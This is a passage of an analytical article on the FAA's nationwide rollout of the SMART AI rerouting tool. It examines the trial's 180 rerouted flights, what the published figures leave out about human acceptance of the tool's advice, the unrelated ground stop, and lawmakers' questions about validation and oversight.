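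Starting all 22 centres together also meant the FAA lost an easy way to measure SMART's effect. It could have added a few centres at a time in random order and compared delays at centres with and without the system. Weather and holiday traffic would have affected both groups, so a lasting difference would probably have been due to SMART. The comparison would have been imperfect, since a delay in Atlanta can spread to Boston, but much better than comparing November with October.

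Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working AI tool like SMART, though Eurocontrol is testing one.

### What the 180 flights show

The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and about 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons in total. SMART therefore helped reroute an average of 3.6 flights a day, out of the more than 45,000 daily US flights reported by AeroXplorer.

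A small number is reasonable for a cautious trial in one region, and the system could still be worth the money. The contract costs about $200,000 a day on average. If each minute saved were worth $100, including fuel, the software would cover that cost by saving 10 minutes on 200 flights a day, which is fewer than one flight in 200. The $100 is an assumption, but the target would look out of reach for a national system only if the result were wrong by a large factor. The trial does not show that SMART can save that much time.

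The FAA credits SMART with cutting 42 minutes from a flight from Tampa to Dallas, although that route goes nowhere near Washington, where the trial took place. The specialists may have already been trying out recommendations elsewhere. If so, the 180 flights came from a wider area than Washington alone, and the benefit was spread more thinly.

The savings are also estimates, because the FAA must predict how long each flight would have taken on its original route. Traffic managers already reroute flights around storms without AI, and might have found some of the same routes. The figures also leave out effects on other aircraft. Sending one flight through a gap in the weather could make another wait.

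#### What the figures leave out

For judging trust, the biggest omission is the advice that people rejected. The FAA's announcement did not say how many recommendations SMART had produced, how many the specialists, the command centre or local managers had turned down, or how many turned out to be wrong. Very different behaviour could lie behind the same 180 flights. In these invented cases, each recommendation concerns one flight, and the 180 are those on which people accepted good advice:

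| What managers did | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose carefully | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 10% |
| Accepted everything | 180 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejected most advice | 180 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 80% |

In the first case, the software is poor and the people using it are good at spotting its mistakes, so the FAA would need to improve the forecasts. In the second, the software is good but nobody is checking it, so the FAA would need to make the reviews stricter. In the third, the software is good but underused, so the FAA would need to show managers why they should trust it more. The FAA's published figures are not enough to determine which response is needed.

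The 180 reroutes are too few to show much about rare mistakes. Even if none had caused a problem, the true rate of bad ones could plausibly be as high as one in 60. That might be tolerable if a bad recommendation causes a delay of a few minutes, but not if it regularly overloads a controller.

Having people review the advice at several stages should catch some errors, although the lawmakers pointed out that automation bias can weaken such checks, particularly when staff are overworked. The order of the reviews may also matter, because specialists in Washington and the national command centre have already passed a recommendation on by the time it reaches a local manager. A manager who refuses it is therefore also disagreeing with headquarters. The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give to SMART's advice and whether controllers could override it after their managers had accepted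 it, and the statement that "humans decide" does not answer either question.

### The ground stop

On Friday 13 November, three days after the extension, a communications failure led the FAA to halt takeoffs nationwide. People immediately asked whether SMART was responsible. Officials at the FAA and two government departments said it was not, and ASI said neither its products nor their integration with the FAA's systems caused the failure.

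The FAA ruled SMART out, saying that the cause was a telecommunications failure and that the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). This explanation is better than a bare denial because an independent engineer could check it. It is also plausible, since a planning tool whose advice travels from office to office is unlikely to cause a telecommunications failure, and the critics whom Ortutay and Funk quote do not blame SMART for it.

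The FAA would have been easier to believe if it had answered the earlier questions. People who did not know how SMART connected to other systems had little to judge by except the timing, which looked suspicious. The government was also slow to explain. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Ranking Members Larsen, Carson Statement on Last Night’s Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), Democrats Rick Larsen and André Carson complained that the administration had "waited hours" to share answers. They expected to hear from Bedford at a hearing in early December.

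In that week's coverage, Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, made perhaps the most sensible case for caution. O'Donnell thought SMART could be useful with proper guardrails, but wanted a way to verify its output and warned against trusting it too much until it had "proven itself time and time again". Promises about human control cannot provide that track record.

### What lawmakers still want to know

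Twenty-four House Democrats led by Larsen wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They said they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the agency had properly validated SMART before extending it. They asked what data it had used, and how air traffic control would keep running if the software failed.

Politics probably explains some of the pressure, since the lawmakers who signed these letters are in opposition. But a careful engineer would ask many of the same questions. In October they asked for the signed safety assessment, if there was one, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether the government had classified it as "high-impact" AI. Federal policy lists traffic control as an example of high-impact AI, and requires such systems to have testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment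 and enough training for the people who use them. SMART might fall outside that category because it only plans traffic. If so, the FAA could briefly explain why.

Of the lawmakers' October questions, the most useful for judging whether people are using SMART well would be whether the FAA records each recommendation and whether staff accepted or overrode it. The FAA could also record the weather, the reason for any override and what happened to the traffic afterwards. Because people already make a decision at every stage, collecting this would take little extra work. Controllers could then look up how SMART had performed in their own airspace, in the conditions they find hardest.

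Such a log would depend on staff being willing to report bad advice. The November letter also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The reports are unconfirmed, but even a rumour of retaliation could discourage people from recording SMART's mistakes, which would make the system look more reliable than it is.
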